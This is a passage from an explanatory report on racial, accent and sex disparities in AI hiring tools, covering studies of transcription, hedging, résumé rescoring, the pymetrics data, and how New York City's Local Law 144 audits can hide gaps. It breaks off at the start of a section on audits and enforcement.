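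Newer recognizers make far fewer errors on mainstream American speech, but the gaps between accents have not reliably closed. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate, so the gaps they report are worst cases. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The recordings cover foreign and British accents, so the results can't be used to update Koenecke's figures for Black Americans. Southwell, Cholendiran and D'Mello found that OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recognizer, was less accurate for Black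 tutors than for white ones.

Changing the speech recognizer can matter as much as changing the prompt. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore-accented English, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. An employer should therefore record the recognizer and its version as part of the configuration.

The four-fifths rule can easily miss a gap in pass rates between accents, because employers keep records by race and sex. Suppose 30 of 100 Asian applicants have a strong foreign accent, and 20% of those 30 pass. Half of the other 70 pass, and so do half of white applicants. The ratio of the Asian pass rate to the white pass rate is then 0.82, which satisfies the rule, but the ratio for the 30 applicants with the accent is 0.40.

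Transcription errors don't necessarily lower scores, however. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, once by hand and four times with software. The commercial recognizers were biased in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and first language. But when the researchers trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript, the errors did not meaningfully change the differences between groups' scores, or how well the scores matched the observed ratings for each group.

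Those were trained models, which can learn during training to give little weight to words that the recognizer often gets wrong. A language model with a rubric has not been trained on the employer's transcripts in this way. It may infer what a garbled sentence meant from context, or it may lower the candidate's score for poor communication. An employer can test which happens by having people correct a few hundred transcripts and comparing the model's scores for the two versions.

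### Hedged and confident answers

Even a perfect transcript preserves how a candidate speaks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models penalize hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". For each of 100 interview questions, mainly for software engineers, they wrote a confident answer and a hedged answer meant to have the same content. Seven open models, with 1.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each model scored 20 simulated ten-question interviews in each style.

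Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, about 20% lower. (The study's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident average was.) Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, at 1.30 points. The experiment's software used a cut-off of 3.0 for advancing candidates. On average, all seven models scored hedged answers below that cut-off, and six of the seven scored confident answers above it.

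The penalty for hedging also affected judgments of skills that have little to do with style. Kharchenko and colleagues read the reasons Llama-3.3-70B gave for its decisions and found that it credited the candidate with at least basic technical understanding in seven of 11 confident interviews but only two of 11 hedged ones. The rubric may have contributed to this, because the model had to rate every answer on "clarity, relevance, and depth", so style could affect the score even on technical questions.

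Some of the gap may reflect differences in content. When asked about balancing several projects, the confident candidate describes using task management tools, setting priorities and allocating time. The hedged candidate describes trying to prioritize by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines, but doesn't mention a tool. An interviewer might also reasonably hear "fairly comfortable using Python" as a weaker claim than "I know how to use Python", although the researchers count the two as equivalent.

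The hedging penalty probably has little effect on women's selection rate. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. One of the experiment's hedged answers has one hedge in 18 words, or about 55 per 1,000. If the penalty is proportional to the number of hedges, the difference between women and men would lower women's scores by only about 0.02 points on the five-point scale. The penalty matters much more for people who hedge heavily, and for any group whose speech differs more than men's and women's did in that study.

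Non-native grammar had a less consistent effect. In a second test, Kharchenko and colleagues removed words that many learners of English omit, such as "the" and "a", from the answers. Four of the seven models rated the edited answers significantly differently from the originals.

Telling the models not to penalize hedging reduced the average gap by only 11%. Adding examples and asking for reasoning brought the reduction to 23%. Further training seemed to reduce the gap by 66%, but this figure compares seven models before training with the five that the researchers were able to train. For those five alone, the reduction was 59%. The training rewarded the models for giving both answers the same score, not for telling good answers from bad ones, so a model that gave every answer a 1 would have done well.

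### UK and Indian transcripts

Real interviews can show much larger gaps. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded video interviews with job seekers and analyzed 99 transcripts from India and 95 from the UK group. They replaced names and places with placeholders, then had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, act as recruiters for an unspecified professional job. The models rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on items about hireability, positive impression, storytelling and self-promotion.

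The published statistics count how often an Indian transcript outscored a UK one among all 9,405 possible pairs. When GPT-4o scored hireability, the Indian transcript scored higher in about 24% of pairs, with ties counted as half. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, that would correspond to a gap of 1.0 standard deviation. The table converts each result this way and adds the impact ratio at a cut-off that half of the UK transcripts pass. Neither the conversion nor the cut-off comes from the study, and the real scores did not follow a bell curve, so the figures are approximate.

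| What the model rated | GPT-4o: gap in standard deviations | GPT-4o: impact ratio | Gemini: gap in standard deviations | Gemini: impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Positive impression | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Storytelling | 1.1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Self-promotion | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The hireability scores would still fail the four-fifths rule with a more lenient cut-off. If 84% of the UK transcripts passed, the ratio with GPT-4o would be about 0.60.

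The rubric made a large difference. Gemini scored the same transcripts each time, but its ratio would violate the four-fifths rule on three of the measures and satisfy it on self-promotion, where its gap was not statistically significant. The self-promotion items covered fairly specific behavior, such as making people aware of accomplishments, while the hireability items covered general impressions, such as whether the candidate was "top-notch". One item under positive impression was whether the interviewee "looked competent". Nobody can judge this from a transcript, yet both models rated the Indian candidates significantly lower on it.

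It is much less clear that the gap reflects cultural bias. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university. The UK participants were native English speakers from a paid research panel, and 50 of them were 30 or older. Some questions were about work experience and leadership, and older candidates usually have more of both. Rao and colleagues transcribed both groups' interviews with a small version of Whisper, which may have made more errors with Indian accents. They also had no human ratings of the same interviews to show how large a gap a trained interviewer would have found.

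They checked whether measurable features of the language explained the gap. After they controlled for vocabulary, sentence length, ease of reading, hedging and assertive words, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability. Longer sentences and easier reading were associated with lower scores. Hedging had no significant relationship with scores, unlike in the experiment by Kharchenko and colleagues, possibly because the answers in that experiment contained far more hedges than natural speech does.

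### Adding up the competencies

The total can violate the four-fifths rule when no single competency does. If *k* competency scores each have a gap of *d* standard deviations between two groups, and each pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the gap in the total is

*d* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a rubric has five competencies, the two groups' average scores differ by 0.22 standard deviations on each, and the correlation between any two competencies is 0.58. At a cut-off that half of the higher-scoring group passes, each competency alone has an impact ratio of 0.83. The total score has a gap of 0.27 standard deviations and an impact ratio of 0.79, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The gap is larger in the total because adding scores averages out some of the noise in each, as averaging repeated runs does.

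The gap in the total score also depends on how the competencies are weighted. Given the gaps in the table above, Indian candidates would be much further behind on a total that counted only hireability and storytelling than on one based mostly on self-promotion. An employer should therefore calculate the gap for every competency as well as for the total, and be able to explain how each weight relates to the job.

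### How reliable the scores are

An interview score can change because the model scores the same transcript differently on a second call, or because the candidate answers differently on another day. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (2024), Liff, Mondragon and colleagues compared the scores that trained models gave to people who had applied more than once, on average about six weeks apart. Across 181,745 pairs of answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.72. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells such assessments.

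A trained model of this kind always gives the same transcript the same score, so the changes came from the answers, the questions and the transcription. A language model can also score the same transcript differently each time. If two scorings of the same transcript had a correlation of 0.90 and everything else stayed as in that study, the correlation between two interviews would fall from 0.72 to about 0.65 (0.72 × 0.90). Published figures on how consistently language models score the same interview answers are hard to find, but any employer can measure this by scoring a few hundred transcripts twice.

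Agreement between language models and human raters is better documented, though mostly outside hiring. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 100 excerpts from research interviews. Their agreement with the median human rating averaged 0.74 and 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two variations of the prompt gave 0.71 and 0.67. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations that tested conflict resolution and project management. On Cohen's kappa, a similar scale, agreement between two experts was 0.45 to 0.64, and a language model agreed with the experts about as well.

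Human ratings are an imperfect standard. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), a collection of recorded video interviews, the reliability of raters' scores for interview performance was only 0.38, or 0.58 when the calculation ignored differences in how harshly raters scored. A model can't be expected to match such ratings closely, and one that did might be copying the raters' errors.

A model's scores can also agree closely with human ratings overall while penalizing one group. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.74 with human ratings, and the raters see no difference between two equally large groups. Lowering the model's scores for one group by 0.3 standard deviations reduces the correlation only to about 0.73. But at a cut-off that half of the other group passes, the impact ratio drops from 1.0 to 0.76. The overall agreement with human raters that a vendor reports therefore does not, alone, rule out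 such a penalty.

### Whether the scores predict job performance

Where the law requires validation, it requires evidence that the scores relate to the job, and agreement with raters is at best indirect evidence of that. Neither of the main transcript-scoring experiments could provide more direct evidence, because Rao and colleagues interviewed people who were not applying to a particular employer, and Kharchenko and colleagues had no real candidates.

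The evidence for the trained models is somewhat better. Liff and colleagues hired 30 people and trained them to rate answers on 15 competencies, using scales that described weak, middling and strong behavior for each. At least two people rated every answer, and the reliability of their average rating was 0.66. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the ratings from numbers representing which words appeared in each transcript and what they meant in context. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. Because the ratings were not perfectly reliable, even a model that captured everything consistent in them could have reached only about 0.81, the square root of their reliability.

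The researchers then compared scores with performance measures at five organizations, including customers' satisfaction with call center staff and supervisors' ratings of maintenance workers. The average correlation was 0.24. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, an employee with an above-average interview score has about a 58% chance of being an above-average performer, compared with 42% for someone with a below-average score. Scores with this accuracy are useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but they will often be wrong about individual applicants.

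By the study's standards, the gaps between groups were minimal to small. For sex, race and age, they ranged from 0.14 standard deviations against a group to 0.06 in its favor. In the samples from individual employers, the largest gap by sex or race was 0.20. Even gaps this small can violate the four-fifths rule when the cut-off is strict. If only a tenth of the higher-scoring group passes, a gap of 0.20 gives an impact ratio of 0.69, and a gap of 0.14 gives 0.78. The true gaps by race may be somewhat larger, because in the main sample software guessed each applicant's race from a video image with about 87% accuracy, and such errors make the measured gaps smaller.

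Liff and colleagues kept the gaps small partly by adding a penalty to the regression that reduced differences between groups but also made the scores somewhat less accurate. Two psychologists chose the strength of the penalty. An employer that gives a transcript and a rubric to a general-purpose language model has no comparable setting. It also can't cite the correlation of 0.24 to validate its own scores, even if it uses the same questions, because its scores come from a different procedure.

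### When AI asks the questions and people judge the answers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the large field experiment mentioned earlier, tested a different use of the technology, in which AI interviewed applicants but human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardized test. Among the 70,000 randomly assigned applicants, those the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer.

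The result concerns how well an AI draws out information, and the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* describes the AI agents in those terms. The result does not show that a language model can score an interview. An AI interviewer could still affect adverse impact, for instance by mishearing some accents and asking confusing follow-up questions. Because the assignment was random, an employer with such data could compute the impact ratio separately for each kind of interviewer and attribute any reliable difference to the interviewer.

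### Why name swaps fit interviews poorly

Experimenters can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest as it is, but signs of a candidate's background are harder to isolate in an interview because they are part of the voice and wording of the answers that the employer wants to assess. For example, replacing "we managed to finish" with "I delivered the project" may make a transcript sound like a different person, but it also changes what the candidate claims to have done.

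Rao and colleagues gave each of 50 of their Indian transcripts eight names that varied by sex, caste and region, and had GPT-4o score all 400 versions. Caste and region had no significant effect, and small effects of sex did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. An auditor who ran only this test might have approved the scorer, although its hireability scores for the Indian and UK groups were about one standard deviation apart. The researchers did not put British names on Indian transcripts, so the experiment can't show how much a name contributes to that gap. The name swaps in the study of teacher applications also left the phrasing of each interview transcript unchanged.

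A recent commercial audit, Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026), has the same limitation. It reports an impact ratio of 0.99 for women, based on real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women. It had too little real data on race, so a language model played candidates under names chosen for each racial group. The lowest ratio by race was 0.96. No one with an accent or a dialect spoke in those tests, so they provide little evidence about the parts of the system where the studies of speech and phrasing found the largest gaps. For the real interviews, the audit counted a score at or above the median as a pass. About 73% of candidates passed, so more than a fifth had exactly the median score. The ratio for women could be lower at an employer that advances only the top tenth.

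Other tests suit interviews better. An auditor can isolate the effect of pronunciation by having speakers with different accents read the same script, then comparing the transcripts and the scores. To study phrasing, the auditor can prepare two versions of an answer, as Kharchenko and colleagues did, and ask experts in the job whether the versions show the same skill. Neither method covers everything that differs between real candidates.

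For real interviews, the auditor can ask trained raters to score corrected transcripts without knowing who the candidates are. If the raters' scores for two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations and the model's differ by 0.4, most of the model's gap is absent from the raters' scores. Scoring the corrected transcripts with the same model would then show how much of the excess comes from transcription errors. But the raters may share some of the model's biases about accented grammar or hesitant speech, so a match between the two gaps doesn't show that the job justifies either one.

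## Studies of real applicants' outcomes

Most of the experiments described so far used invented candidates, altered résumés or paid participants, so their impact ratios depend on whom the researchers chose to include. To measure adverse impact on real applicants, researchers need their applications and a record of each applicant's race and sex. Employers and vendors rarely share either. Researchers with such data have either rescored old applications with language models or analyzed a commercial system's past decisions.

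### Rescoring past applications

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Eitan Anzenberg and three colleagues at the hiring-software company Eightfold compared nine language models with Match Score, Eightfold's own product. Each model scored about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers knew each candidate's outcome and counted an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as a success.

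Software removed names, locations, phone numbers and other personal details from the résumés and put the rest into a standard format. The prompt contained six criteria, including skills, seniority and relevant experience, and an instruction not to judge candidates on protected characteristics. Candidates had reported their sex, race or both, and the researchers used this information only to compare results.

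Each model's cut-off was its own median score, and everyone at or above it passed. GPT-4o passed about 68% because of ties at the median.

The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random scores would give 0.50.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex combined |
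|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

All nine language models satisfied the four-fifths rule by sex. Eight violated it by race, and all nine violated it for at least one combination of race and sex. The models never received the candidates' names, so names can't explain the gaps. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias that the models picked up in training, but they could also come from differences in qualifications or in the jobs that each group applied for. The study doesn't report how often employers chose candidates from each group, so it can't show whether the models widened an existing gap.

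The evidence is also weaker for some models than for others. GPT-4o's low ratio by race comes from Native American candidates, 59% of whom passed, compared with 77% of Asian candidates. Its ratio was 0.86 for Black candidates and 0.94 for Hispanic candidates. The margin of error suggests that the sample had only 300 to 400 Native American candidates, and the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85. For Llama 3.1-405B, the whole interval is below 0.8. The researchers also picked the lowest ratio from seven racial groups, or 14 combinations of race and sex, and chance alone lowers such a minimum.

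### How far to trust a vendor's comparison

All four authors work for the company that makes Match Score, the product that performed better, and they conclude by warning employers against off-the-shelf language models. This conflict of interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but several features of the study's design favored Match Score.

The measure of success may favor Match Score. The sample comes from the data for Eightfold's own bias audit, so recruiters may have seen Match Scores when deciding whom to interview. If a high score made an interview more likely, Match Score would predict interviews well partly because it had influenced them. Match Score had also learned from earlier hiring data, while the language models received one prompt and no examples. The comparison is a fair test of what an employer gets from a language model without extra work, but it may understate what the model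 could do with more preparation.

Match Score's advantage in accuracy over GPT-4.1 nearly disappears at the median cut-off, where their F1 scores were 0.753 and 0.749 respectively. The F1 score combines the share of passing candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who passed.

The median is also a lenient cut-off for an employer that interviews few applicants. Match Score passed 69.6% of Hispanic women and 62.4% of Native American men, a ratio of 0.897 (slightly below the study's reported minimum of 0.906). If scores follow a bell curve, this is a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. With the same gap, if only a tenth of the Hispanic women passed, the ratio would be about 0.70, and Match Score would violate the four-fifths rule as well. At a cut-off this strict, the gap between Native American and Asian candidates with GPT-4o would give a ratio of about 0.38.

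Independent studies of the same design are hard to find. The closest, by Gaebler and colleagues, covered 801 teaching applications, too few to give precise ratios. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses data from a European freelance marketplace, but for an experiment in which a model acts as the recruiter. Real data contain no definitive record of which candidate was better, so *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) replaces past hiring decisions with generated pairs of résumés in which the right choice is known.

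Anzenberg and colleagues estimate that scoring 1,000 résumés cost about $10 with GPT-4.1 and $0.80 with Llama 4 Maverick, so anyone with the data could repeat the study for around $100 per model. Repeating it would be worthwhile because all nine models have newer successors.

### 1,746 positions screened by pymetrics

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the vendor pymetrics gave Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities better access than most outside researchers get. They received records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not change or block its findings.

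The pymetrics system scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. It did not use language models or read résumés. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The finished model was fixed, so the same game results always produced the same score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because a person was unlikely to consider such an application further.

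Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, then tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.9% |
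| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.8% |

The pooled ratios all satisfy the four-fifths rule, consistent with an earlier analysis by pymetrics. But of the 772 positions tested for adverse impact against Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed it. These positions were often popular, so they received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

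The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and its *z* was at least 1.96 on the pooled two-proportion test. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, a minimum they attribute to EEOC guidance. Thirty is few enough that even a large difference can miss the *z* threshold. If 10 of 15 white applicants and 5 of 15 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.50 but *z* is only 1.8, so the position would not count. Many of the small positions without a finding may have had too few applicants to produce one.

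Hundreds of tests at the 5% level could also produce a few dozen significant results by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. If there are *m* tests, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is no more than

0.05 × *k*/*m*

and accepts the first *k* results as significant. With 772 tests, for example, the 100th result would need a *p*-value of 0.0065 or less, which means a *z* of about 2.7 instead of 1.96. The method aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted results on average, or about four of the 82 positions. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the *z*-test doesn't allow for comparing each group with the highest of several.

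The correction suits a claim about pymetrics as a whole. It is less clearly right for a claim about one employer, because that employer's result would then depend on how many other positions the vendor served. The researchers acknowledge that the 136 uncorrected findings may matter just as much to an agency deciding whom to investigate. An uncorrected finding is a weaker basis for a lawsuit if someone picked that position out of hundreds because its result looked bad.

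### The size and meaning of the gaps

The headline of the *Fortune* article by Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the 25.9% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Of Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. Their applications to these positions were not necessarily rejected because of the disparity. If Black applicants had passed at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 of these 39,986 applications (29%) would have led to a recommendation. The average gap in these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of 6 points.

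Grouping similar jobs also failed to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. The overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81 across computer and mathematical positions, although 17% of those positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group with an overall ratio below 0.8.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, with 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. When the researchers compared combinations of race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Some of the increase over 25.9% probably comes from having more groups, since each group's selection rate is compared with the highest group's rate.

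These findings are a reason for caution about Match Score's high ratios and about any pooled ratio for a language model. Anzenberg and colleagues pooled candidates for many kinds of jobs, so their results can't show whether Match Score or its competitors had adverse impact in particular positions. The 10.6% figure can't be applied to language models because it comes from separately trained models, and a language model that reads a different job description for each opening may vary more or less from job to job than those models did.

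The cause of the disparities is unknown. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), the researcher Sarah Bana said that the games may pick up behavior that is a proxy for race, and that the employees used to train the models were probably not very diverse. She added that the study has no causal evidence. According to the study, pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before deployment. That evidently did not prevent adverse impact among later applicants. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

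The study also does not show that employers broke the law. Only about a third of the applicants whose country is known lived in the United States, so US law would not have covered many of these positions. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random group of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which would provide evidence about some of the people the scorer would have rejected.

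### Applicants who do not report their race

The records lacked race for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants and sex for 52%. Some applicants had declined to answer, and others may never have been asked, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect the information. Bommasani and colleagues left these applicants out of the ratios. They expect their totals are too low as a result, because they missed affected applicants in the positions they tested and could not test many other positions.

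The percentages could be wrong in either direction. A ratio based only on people who report their race is right on average if, within each group, those who pass and those who fail are equally likely to report it. One group can answer less often than another without distorting the ratio, although the smaller sample makes it less precise. Suppose 110 of 200 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants pass, a true ratio of 0.73. Among white applicants, half of those who pass and half of those who fail report their race. Among Black applicants, 60% of those who pass report it, but only 40% of those who fail. The auditor then finds 55 passes among 100 white applicants and 48 among 96 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91.

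This could happen even if applicants answer before they learn the result. People who rush through an assessment may score badly and also skip the survey. The Eightfold data show a sign of this pattern. Match Score passed 62.4% to 65.1% of men in each racial group but only 59.9% of men overall. Unless these figures come from different samples, men who gave their sex but not their race must have passed less often than men who gave both.

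An auditor can look for this problem by comparing the pass rate of applicants who left the question blank with that of those who answered. A large difference is a reason to distrust the ratio, though a small one doesn't prove the ratio is right. It is better to ask every applicant before anyone learns the result, on a form that the scorer never receives.

Another option is to infer race from names. A common method starts with the racial makeup of people who have a given surname in the census, then adjusts it for the applicant's neighborhood. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not try to fill in the missing data. If they had, mistaken labels would have mixed the groups together. Suppose a share *a* of the people labeled Black are Black, a share *b* of those labeled white are white, and everyone belongs to one of these two groups. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who passes,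 then

observed gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1)

If the true pass rates are 50% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants, the true ratio is 0.70. If 95% of the "white" labels and 80% of the "Black" labels are correct, the observed rates are 49% and 38%, and the observed ratio is 0.77. If only 60% of the "Black" labels are correct, the observed ratio is 0.83, which no longer violates the four-fifths rule.

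Mistakes in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap. This is a particular risk with a language model, which may react to the same names that the auditor uses as evidence of race. Suppose 400 white applicants pass at a rate of 50%. Of 100 Black applicants, 50 have distinctive names and pass at a rate of 30%, and the other 50 pass at a rate of 40%. The true ratio is again 0.70, but if the auditor's software recognizes only the distinctive names and labels everyone else white, the measured ratio is 0.61. Name-based estimates can help an auditor decide where to collect better data, but a ratio close to 0.8 that depends on them is weak evidence of whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule.

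### Running the decisions again

Because the pymetrics models were fixed, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20, were recommended for none of them. That is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. These applicants might have chosen unsuitable jobs, or the models might have been so alike that other choices would not have helped.

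Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but real applicants don't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited each person to models that shared applicants with those they had really faced, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. Although the models were fixed, the replay produced results for only 939 of the 1,000 applicants, because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years.

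An auditor of a language model could still compute impact ratios from the saved decisions, but could no longer check an individual decision by repeating it. If a fixed model's record shows a score of 0.43 and the replay gives 0.43, the auditor can trust the record, then change one detail at a time to see which ones affect the score. If a language model gives a different score on the replay, the record may be wrong, the provider may have altered the model, or the software may have sampled different tokens. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported this problem in tests of two commercial recruitment platforms, in which the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts.

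With a random scorer, an auditor can only estimate each applicant's probability of passing. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), an experiment with synthetic candidates, ran each case through each model 20 times at a temperature of 1. Twenty calls leave a typical error of up to 11 percentage points for one candidate. The pymetrics replay covered about 465,000 combinations of applicant and model, so 20 calls for each would take 9.3 million calls. At Eightfold's price for GPT-4.1, this would cost about $93,000, compared with $4,600 for one call each. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor cannot reproduce the original conditions.

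Randomness does have one benefit for applicants. If a fixed model rejects someone, every employer that uses the same model and the same game results will reject them too, and pymetrics reused results for up to 330 days. A language model can reach a different result each time. If an applicant has a 40% chance of passing at each of ten employers and the results are independent, the chance of failing at all ten is only 0.6%.

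However, separate draws don't help much if most models give the same applicant a low chance. Bone and colleagues compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The models consistently rejected 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% after it. Among the post-trained models, the share rejected this way ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, and most of this difference came from lower callback rates for older candidates. The Eightfold and pymetrics studies don't report results by age, so they can't show whether real older applicants have the same problem.

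## Public audits and lawsuits

Researchers usually need a vendor's consent to see real applicants' results, but a law or a lawsuit can force an employer or vendor to disclose them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires some employers to publish impact ratios. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading lawsuit over screening software, job applicants are seeking disclosure through the court.

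### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give a language model's score the same weight as their own reading of the résumé can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply.

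A covered employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

For a tool that passes or fails candidates, the auditor computes the impact ratio as the federal Guidelines do. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the full sample's median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

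Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating that law. But rejected applicants could cite the figure in a disparate-impact suit, which gives an employer that expects a bad result a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law's definition.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning results for real candidates, and they may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This lets a vendor commission one audit for many customers. But if each customer writes its own prompt, the pooled ratio covers a mixture of configurations that no single employer uses. In the earlier example of two recruiters, each prompt violated the four-fifths rule but the pooled ratio did not.

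An auditor who has too few real results for a statistically significant audit may use test data but must explain where it came from. The rules don't specify what the test data should contain, so simulated candidates who differ only in their names could be enough. Such candidates can't show how the tool treats differences in real applicants' careers or speech.

The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives a reason and the group's size and rate. Because the threshold is a share of the data, not a number of people, an auditor could exclude a group of 199 applicants from a pool of 10,000. If 35% of them passed, compared with 50% of everyone else, the gap would have a *z* of 4.2 and be very unlikely to arise by chance. In a pool of 200, a group of ten is too large a share to exclude, even though a ratio based on so few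 people is almost meaningless.

### What the median hides

An auditor can calculate the scoring rate for any range of scores without knowing each employer's cut-off. But the resulting ratio compares the groups at the median, a cut-off that few employers use. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. The median falls halfway between the two averages, so 54% of the higher group and 46% of the lower group score above it, and the published ratio is 0.85. If an employer advances only the top sixth of the higher group and applies the same cut-off to everyone, the actual ratio is about 0.73.

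The ratio at the median stays above 0.8 until the gap between the groups reaches about 0.28 standard deviations. At that gap, an employer that advances a sixth of the higher group would have a real ratio of about 0.64. The median can also make a lenient screen look worse than it is. With the smaller gap of 0.2, the ratio at the median is 0.85, but an employer that passes 84% of the higher group has a real ratio of 0.94.

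Pooling jobs can cause a much larger error. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and the model scores every applicant for the first job higher than every applicant for the second. The median then falls between the two sets of scores, so half of the men and half of the women are above it, and the ratio is 1.00. It would still be 1.00 if the model ranked every woman below every man within each job, because the scoring rate would measure only which job people applied for. An auditor can avoid this by computing a separate median for each job, but the rules don't require it.

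Ties also matter, because language models often return the same few round numbers. The city's formula counts only scores *above* the median. Eightfold's audit of its AI interviewer counted scores *at or above* it, and about 73% of the real candidates passed. Under the city's formula, no more than half of them could have passed. Using that formula could raise or lower the ratio, depending on how many men and women scored exactly at the median.

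### Few audits, and little enforcement

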